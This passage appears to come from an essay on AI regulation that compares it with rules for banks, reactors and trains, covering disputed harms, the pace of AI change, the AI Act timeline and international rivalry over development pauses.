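People also disagree about which harms from AI matter and what to compare them with. Everyone counts a death from COVID-19 as a loss, but the loss from a chatbot's harmful medical advice depends on whether the user would otherwise have seen a good doctor, a bad one or none. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser recall that officials in the early days of steam trains worried that passengers would run out of oxygen at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the danger of exploding boilers. A rule against the wrong danger costs money and, like Britain's influenza plans, can create false confidence.

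AI also changes faster than the things older safety rules protect against. Bank capital absorbs losses the same way it did a century ago, and a sea wall stops the same waves for decades. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the law took effect more than three years after the proposal. Evidence from banks and factories is therefore a better guide to lasting measures, such as trained inspectors and reporting duties, than to detailed technical limits.

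International rivalry is another difference. Japan becomes safer when it improves the defences of its reactors, whatever other countries do, but a country that makes its AI companies stop for a year while foreign rivals are six months behind may let those rivals take the lead with weaker safeguards. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting development in democracies would lower the overall risk, since research would continue in authoritarian states.

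Rivalry between countries is a milder problem for banking regulators, who respond partly through the Basel Committee's shared minimum standards. AI has no comparable body with agreed measurements. Until it does, rivalry is a strong argument against long pauses by a single country, but a much weaker one against testing models or reporting incidents, which take little of a company's time.
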